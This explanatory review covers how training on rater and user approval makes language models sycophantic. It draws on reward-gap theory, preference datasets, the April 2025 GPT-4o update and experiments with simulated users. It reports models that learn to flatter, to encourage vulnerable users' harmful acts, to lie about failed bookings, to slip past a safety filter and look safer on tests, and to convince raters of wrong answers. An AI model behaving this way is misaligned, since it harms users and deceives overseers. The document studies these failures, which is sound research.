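Training on a reward model that sometimes favours agreement doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when it does, for the ideal policy that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Take one prompt that conveys a false belief. Let p be the probability that the base model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, both weighted by how likely the base model is to give each answer. After training, the probability of agreement is p × m₁ / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting p gives the change:

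change in agreement = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Everything on the right is positive except possibly m₁ − m₀, so training increases agreement with the false belief exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average *exponential* reward. Shapira and colleagues state the general result as a covariance. Here, the numerator p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) is the covariance between agreeing and e^(βr) under the base model.

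The factor p(1 − p) also matters. It is largest when the base model is equally likely to give either answer and close to zero when it almost always gives the same one. If a model reliably gives the right answer whatever the user thinks, there is little sycophancy for a moderate push to amplify.

When the push is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × p (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting).

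For small β, only the gap in ordinary mean reward matters.

Now suppose there are just two kinds of answer. The base model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 to 45. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. At β = 1 the odds of agreement rise from 30:70 by a factor of 55/45, which gives about 34%. The weak-push formula predicts nearly the same, since 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.20 adds about 4 points. With a stronger push the results diverge widely, depending on what raters prefer and where the base model starts:

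| β | Starts at 30%, raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 | Starts at 30%, raters prefer correction 55 to 45 | Starts at 1%, raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% | 7% |

A slight preference for agreement, hardly noticeable in a sample of ratings, turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. An equally slight preference for correction nearly eliminates sycophancy.

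Real answers also differ in other ways, such as length and clarity. If these qualities are unrelated to agreement, they multiply m₁ and m₀ by the same factor, so agreement rises just as much. If agreeing answers also tend to be clearer or warmer, agreement rises further, because the formula depends only on which answers score well, whatever the reason.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling, where what counts is an answer's rank among the base model's answers. In the two-answer example, the reward model picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n attempts agrees. With n = 4 the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the same as at β = 10. It would still be 76% if raters had preferred agreement by only 51 to 49, because best-of-n ignores the size of the gap. (With real answers, differences in other qualities would blur this effect.)

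### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and in training on ratings it comes from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs can create it, meaning pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. They define the raters' bias on a prompt as

B = the average, over mixed pairs, of ln(P(rater prefers agreeing) / P(rater prefers correcting)).

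If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the gap in mean reward. Weak training then increases agreement exactly when B is positive.

Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs and still have a negative B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60 to 40, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99 to 1. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the rare losses are so lopsided that they outweigh the frequent wins. Very weak training would reduce agreement in this case.

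Stronger training would increase sycophancy. Once β passes about 0.1 in this example, m₁ is larger than m₀. Because e^(βr) can't fall below zero, very low rewards reduce m₁ less than they reduce the mean reward. As β grows further, the fawning answers nearly disappear and the tactful ones keep becoming more common. A developer who saw that the reward model penalised agreement on average could therefore end up with a model that is more sycophantic and more subtle about it. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a few outstanding corrections reverse the increase as training gets stronger.

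When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters badly, a positive B guarantees a positive gap only if B is large enough compared with the formula's errors. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a bias of 0.20 still guarantees a positive gap as long as the formula's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 3 percentage points on average.

This bias favours the user's view, whichever side of a debate the user takes. A rater might favour agreement both with a user who calls climate change a hoax and with one who exaggerates it. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of example could still learn to reward agreement.

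Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may like answers that seem supportive or spare the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the misconception and choose the answer they think is right. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They conjecture that having other people rate the answers would produce less sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

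### A penalty for agreement

The same formulas suggest a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model, and otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one such policy. Developers can get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

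λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}.

In the two-answer example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at every β. The penalty cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. If ordinary training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

The penalty doesn't make a model less sycophantic than it was before training on ratings. It also needs a detector that can recognise agreement even when the user prompts it or the model expresses it only indirectly. If the detector is unreliable, training would favour answers that agree in ways it misses. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must already know that it is. If it applied to every belief, it would also penalise correct answers that agree with the user.

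Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than cruder ones.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

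The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so the reward models scored correction higher on most questions. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the questions by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to the answers of a separate model. As n grew, agreement increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. After further training with PPO, that model was more sycophantic than before.

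The split by direction is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers measured the gap on one model's answers and tested the prediction on another's. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. They got the two kinds of answer by instructing the model either to support the user or to be accurate, and did not control for length or tone. A reward model that scores encouraging language highly would therefore appear to favour agreement. Some questions also don't involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

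### A weaker preference than expected

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, tested directly whether raters prefer agreement, and whether they prefer it even when it is inappropriate. They used three sets of human choices, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare two models' answers on a public website. Community Alignment records which of four answers people in five countries chose, and its creators designed it to study differences in values.

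A language model identified the claims that users made and assigned each a category such as valid, invalid or contested. It then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgements of whether an answer was sycophantic matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The results cover 18,060 pairs from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment.

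| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less), in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

Raters did lean towards the more agreeable answer, but often where agreement was appropriate. Breaking the gap down by the user's claim shows large differences between the datasets:

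| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which is roughly what one would want. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The small negative figures for Community Alignment may be no different from zero, because the researchers included categories with little more than 100 comparisons.

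Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement separately. The preferred answer was slightly more likely to contain it, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was also 4.1 points less likely to challenge the user inappropriately. The researchers conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who had earlier found that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic.

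### How a small preference can have a large effect

The 2-point gap looks small because it is an average over all pairs, most of which can't teach a model anything about sycophancy. In Chatbot Arena, both answers contained inappropriate agreement or neither did in 80.3% of pairs. Only the preferred answer contained it in 10.9%, and only the rejected one did in 8.8%. Among the pairs that differed, raters therefore chose the sycophantic answer about 55% of the time, as in the two-answer example.

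The same calculation gives 58 to 42 for HH-RLHF and almost 50 to 50 for Community Alignment. Training can strongly amplify a weak average preference. If the base model agreed 30% of the time, a push of β = 5 would raise this to about 68% with the HH-RLHF preference, 56% with Chatbot Arena's and 32% with Community Alignment's. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the calculation treats every prompt alike and the answers in the datasets came from many models rather than one base model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train any models on these choices.

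An average can also hide amplification. Suppose agreeing answers have the higher reward on 35% of questions, as Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest, and correcting answers have the higher reward on the other 65%. Suppose also that the reward gap is 0.20 in each case and that the base model agrees 30% of the time in both groups. At β = 10, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second. The overall rate is still 30%, so a developer tracking only that number would miss the increase in sycophancy on the first group.

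This may help to explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised answers with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 attempts made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a mistaken attribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model came to give more biased feedback and repeat mistaken attributions more often. The two experiments used different prompts and started from different models, so the reward gaps may also have differed.

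### Judges without raters, and sycophancy without training

Replacing people with automated judges may not remove the problem. From a large list of values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a language-model judge favour sycophantic answers. They had another model write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

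For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, with a judge that emphasised the value, and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then tested the models on about 3,300 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the value emphasised and 36.93% with it suppressed. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, and models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values.

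A neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The researchers had also picked the values to produce an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can train a model to agree without any human rater, but not how often this happens in practice.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. The researchers gave 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had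 little effect, and a long earlier conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced agreement.

The profile can't have changed what the models had learned, since their weights stayed the same. Training may have made them sensitive to such information, but the experiment doesn't show which stage. The users were also synthetic, and none of the messages contained a valid claim, so a model that contradicted everyone would have got a perfect score.

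### How much of the blame falls on approval

Some sycophancy exists before training on ratings begins. Sharma and colleagues found it at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which suggests it came from the base model or the demonstrations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models through their training stages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. When the user named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

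Those later versions include models that had only imitated demonstrations, so learning to behave like an assistant seems to be enough to make a model give way like this, before anyone compares two answers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that imitation caused most of the loss of truthfulness in their models. Ratings then act on an existing habit. According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, they can amplify or reduce it, but they can't create it in a model that never agrees.

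Ratings are still partly responsible, because training on them could have removed the habit. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. In one test, they asked a model for sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions and had a reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies to each. About 75% of the replies chosen by Claude 2's reward model still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The ideal judge's figure was above zero presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction to choose.

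Both judges approved single answers without seeing any consequences, so the difference between 75% and 25% comes from what they approved of. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, Claude 2's reward model chose fewer sycophantic replies, without any new ratings. Community Alignment also suggests that people don't always reward inappropriate agreement, but its raters, instructions and topics differ from those of the other datasets, and nobody has isolated which of these differences matters.

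Approval training itself therefore causes less sycophancy than the early findings suggested. A developer can choose raters who don't favour agreement, balance the claims they see, and ask them to reward correction. These measures counter a preference for agreement, but they help much less when the rater shares the user's misconception or can't tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, because a rater who wants to reward the correct answer must first recognise it.

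## When users do the rating

A developer can choose its paid raters, give them instructions and check their work, but it can't do this with its chatbot's users. Users' ratings are free, though, and keep coming in. Users also know things that paid raters don't, such as what they wanted and whether a suggested fix worked.

Users differ from paid raters in less helpful ways too. They rate answers to their own questions, sometimes about their own conduct, so a frank answer can hurt. Nobody tells them to reward honesty. They usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer, without seeing a franker alternative. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it. It can only learn tricks that work on raters on average, whereas a user's messages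 reveal a good deal about the person giving the rating. (Anthropic's crowdworkers fell in between, because they rated replies in their own conversations.)

Users may also come back. That gives developers another measure of approval, with a horizon much longer than one reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on users' ratings is an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. How much weight OpenAI gave each signal shaped the model.

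The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

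A modest change in how much users' ratings count can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.3 more than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.4 less on users' ratings. If users' ratings count half as much as the main signal, the frank reply leads by 0.1. If they count equally, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. Training can turn a small lead like this into a large change in behaviour.

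Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

According to OpenAI, no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

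OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March update was one of them.

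OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, planned an early trial that users could opt into, and gave more weight to hands-on testing.

The case is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model worse, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the same model with and without the thumbs data. The Times account of the internal inquiry is more definite about the cause, and attributes the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

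The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. If users' ratings had taught the model to flatter, asking more users whether they liked it would tend to confirm the mistake. The expert testers could notice the problem because they were judging the model by something other than how much they liked its answers.

This may still have been one-step approval. OpenAI describes the thumbs data as feedback on individual responses. If training credited each rating only to the response that earned it, it did not reward a reply for making the user more appreciative the next day. The choice of which version to release had a longer horizon. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, people who tried the winning version were more likely to come back to it daily.

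Choosing between model versions by how often users return favours anything that brings people back, including effects that build up over many conversations. But this selection is weak compared with training. One choice among five versions provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about what brings users back, although repeating the choice with every update would add more. Flattery that earns an immediate thumbs-up is enough to explain most of what users complained about.

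### How people rate an answer that takes their side

The people in OpenAI's test may have liked the update for other reasons, such as its gains in ability. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) varied the agreement itself. It studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with a stated belief. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user but still flatters them.

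The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Their 11,587 prompts included requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or deceptive acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They took the user's side in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful or deceptive acts. For ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 48% more often. The charts subtract the human rate from the models' rate, so the 49% and 48% are probably percentage points.

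For advice and harmful acts, these rates leave out answers that took no explicit position. The median model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The figures therefore show which way models lean when they judge the user, not how often they judge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, say they tested the models between March and August 2025. Their version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so the April update can't explain that model's results.

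The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had found the person at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

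| | Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI advice (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

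People also trusted the affirming chatbot more, and often called it "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Telling participants the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

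The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved well, so they had good reason to give the second chatbot a low rating. Part of the difference in participants' beliefs may also come from the disapproving chatbot making them doubt themselves. The imagined disputes are better evidence about ratings, because there the disapproving reply matched the forum's verdict and people still rated it lower.

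These results show three problems with using users' approval as a training signal. Users rate a reply after reading it, and by then the reply may have changed the belief that the rating depends on. Someone whom the chatbot has just convinced that they were right will naturally think it gave good advice. The other person in the dispute, who may never get an apology, doesn't get to rate the reply. And users who think the affirming chatbot is objective can't correct for flattery, because they don't know they are rewarding it.

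It is less clear that a personal stake makes people worse raters. People rated the affirming reply higher by about the same amount whether they imagined a dispute or discussed their own, although the two designs differ too much for a clean comparison. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that separate raters would produce less sycophantic models therefore still needs a direct test, in which users and outsiders rate the same replies.

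Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on any of these ratings, but their figures show what a developer who did would be rewarding. In the first two experiments, people rated a single reply, as in one-step approval. In the third, they rated a whole conversation, and training on that rating could credit an early reply for its effect on later ones. People rated affirmation higher in both cases.

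### Training a model to find the users it can influence

Williams and colleagues had already tested what happens when developers train on such ratings, using simulated users in place of people. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round the model answered thousands of users, played by a second language model that also rated the answers. The researchers treated the highest- and lowest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then trained the model with KTO, a method that can learn from single rated answers instead of pairs, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

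They used four settings in which a harmful answer would please the user:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
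- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.

The original model had almost always behaved well in the first three settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

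Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment and made only some users easy to influence. Short background texts described these users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper advice. It could learn this even if the texts didn't call these users gullible, as long as the texts differed in some way between the two groups.

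Such a small share is enough because the formula for the ideal policy sets the probabilities of answers to each prompt using only that prompt's rewards, so the number of other users who would object doesn't matter. Suppose vulnerable users prefer the encouraging reply nine to one, everyone else prefers the honest reply nine to one, and the base model finds the two equally likely. If the model can't tell who will rate it and 2% of raters are vulnerable, raters overall choose the encouraging reply 11.6% of the time, and at β = 1 the model gives it to everyone at that rate. If the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, the model gives the encouraging reply to those users 90% of the time and to everyone else 10% of the time. A larger β widens the difference.

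In practice, a small group also supplies few ratings, so a model could fail to learn the distinction. In this experiment, a group of 2% still supplied enough ratings for the model to learn it.

The researchers then tried two kinds of safeguard, first mixing established safety data, including Anthropic's comparisons, into the training data. Even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

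The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worst at recognising this sort of subtle influence. In the therapy and political settings, it removed much of the overt harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

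Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained model and the original, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A test that samples typical prompts can easily miss behaviour that occurs only with a few unusual users.

These results apply to real chatbots only to the extent that real users resemble the simulated ones. The researchers acknowledge that the fourth setting is unrealistic, and they had no ratings from real people. Their results show that training can find a vulnerable minority if one exists, but they don't show how large that minority is. The model is also small and old by current standards, although the argument from the formula doesn't depend on the model's size.

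Two of the four settings, therapy and political conversations, used pure one-step approval. Each conversation lasted one reply, so the model didn't need to plan ahead to exploit anyone. The booking and first-time advice conversations lasted two replies, and a reply could earn credit for what the user did next. In the advice setting, the user's approval also depended on how the harmful act turned out, and MONA is meant to exclude that kind of dependence on results. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. The experiments therefore don't establish whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

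### From liking an answer to coming back

After the April update, OpenAI proposed a longer horizon as part of the remedy. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that OpenAI cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. OpenAI also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. These are measures of the product's success, and OpenAI did not say that it used them as rewards in training.

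The difference matters for safety because the incentive for multi-step reward hacking would come back if training gave a reply credit for a return visit days later. The model could then gain from making users dependent on it, or from leaving a problem half solved even if that reply got a worse rating at the time.

A longer horizon might not even cure the flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants said that they were more likely to return to the chatbot that affirmed them, and OpenAI's testers reportedly did return more often to the sycophantic version. Neither group had long to grow tired of it, so satisfaction after several months could look different. Usage is a poor substitute for well-being in any case. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Lonely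 or distressed people may simply use it more.)

Some developers keep the reward immediate but choose one that predicts later use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to predict when users will click a "Love" reaction. The researchers justify this choice partly by the reaction's correlation with long-term retention. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. Each reply still earns credit only for its own reaction, so the incentive is single-step. The researchers warn that the reward model mainly captures positive tone, and recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The correlation with retention in past data could also break down once training pushes hard for the reaction.

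*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) goes further by predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different lengths of time. Developers can then reward some behaviours and penalise others, which might help them spot a model that gets immediate reactions but leads to worse results later. This protection depends on someone noticing and penalising the bad pattern, because the longer horizon brings back the incentive to produce it.

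Immediate ratings from real users can also favour answers they may later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from people using Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more thumbs-up ratings than usual. In artificial tests, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. The study offers two possible explanations: a weakness of short-term preferences, and a lasting human wish to defer. If the second is right, asking users again a month later wouldn't change their ratings much.

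Developers can make a model less agreeable, but some users object. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users said GPT-5 was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

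OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o for retirement on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day. Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. A company guided only by their approval would have kept GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model, available to them.

The idea behind MONA suggests another remedy, keeping the reward immediate but finding an overseer with better foresight. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write grading criteria for complex conversations. A physician can disapprove of a reply that feeds a delusion, even if the user loves it, without waiting to see whether the user returns. But a physician reading a transcript knows less about the user's life than the user does, and may not notice when the user's account is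 misleading.

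## Answers that convince raters without being right

Raters who don't want to be flattered can still approve a wrong answer because it looks right. This differs from sycophancy, where a reply wins approval by siding with the user. For example, a tenant with no opinion on the matter asks whether a lease allows subletting, and the chatbot cites a clause that doesn't exist. The tenant wants the truth but might approve the answer anyway, because they haven't read all forty pages of the lease.

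Raters may approve wrong answers when checking them takes more time or knowledge than they have. Training can then raise approval by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones harder to spot. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which is 60% overall. To reach 70% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 75% of the time. It could also reach 70% without becoming more accurate, by getting raters to approve 60% of its wrong answers. On a hard task, making wrong answers more convincing may be much easier to learn.

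### Three minutes for a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people on two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, taken from a dataset called QuALITY, the model got a passage, a question and two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. Raters had the passage too, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

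In the programming task, taken from the APPS benchmark, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

The researchers first trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then trained them further with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitates raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the substitute reward and a human rater's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two human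 raters' verdicts.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. They earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
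| Change in true accuracy | Hardly any | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters in the first column had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random. The last row counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it failed.

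Carelessness doesn't explain it either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten made more errors than before, as did about three-quarters of the readers.

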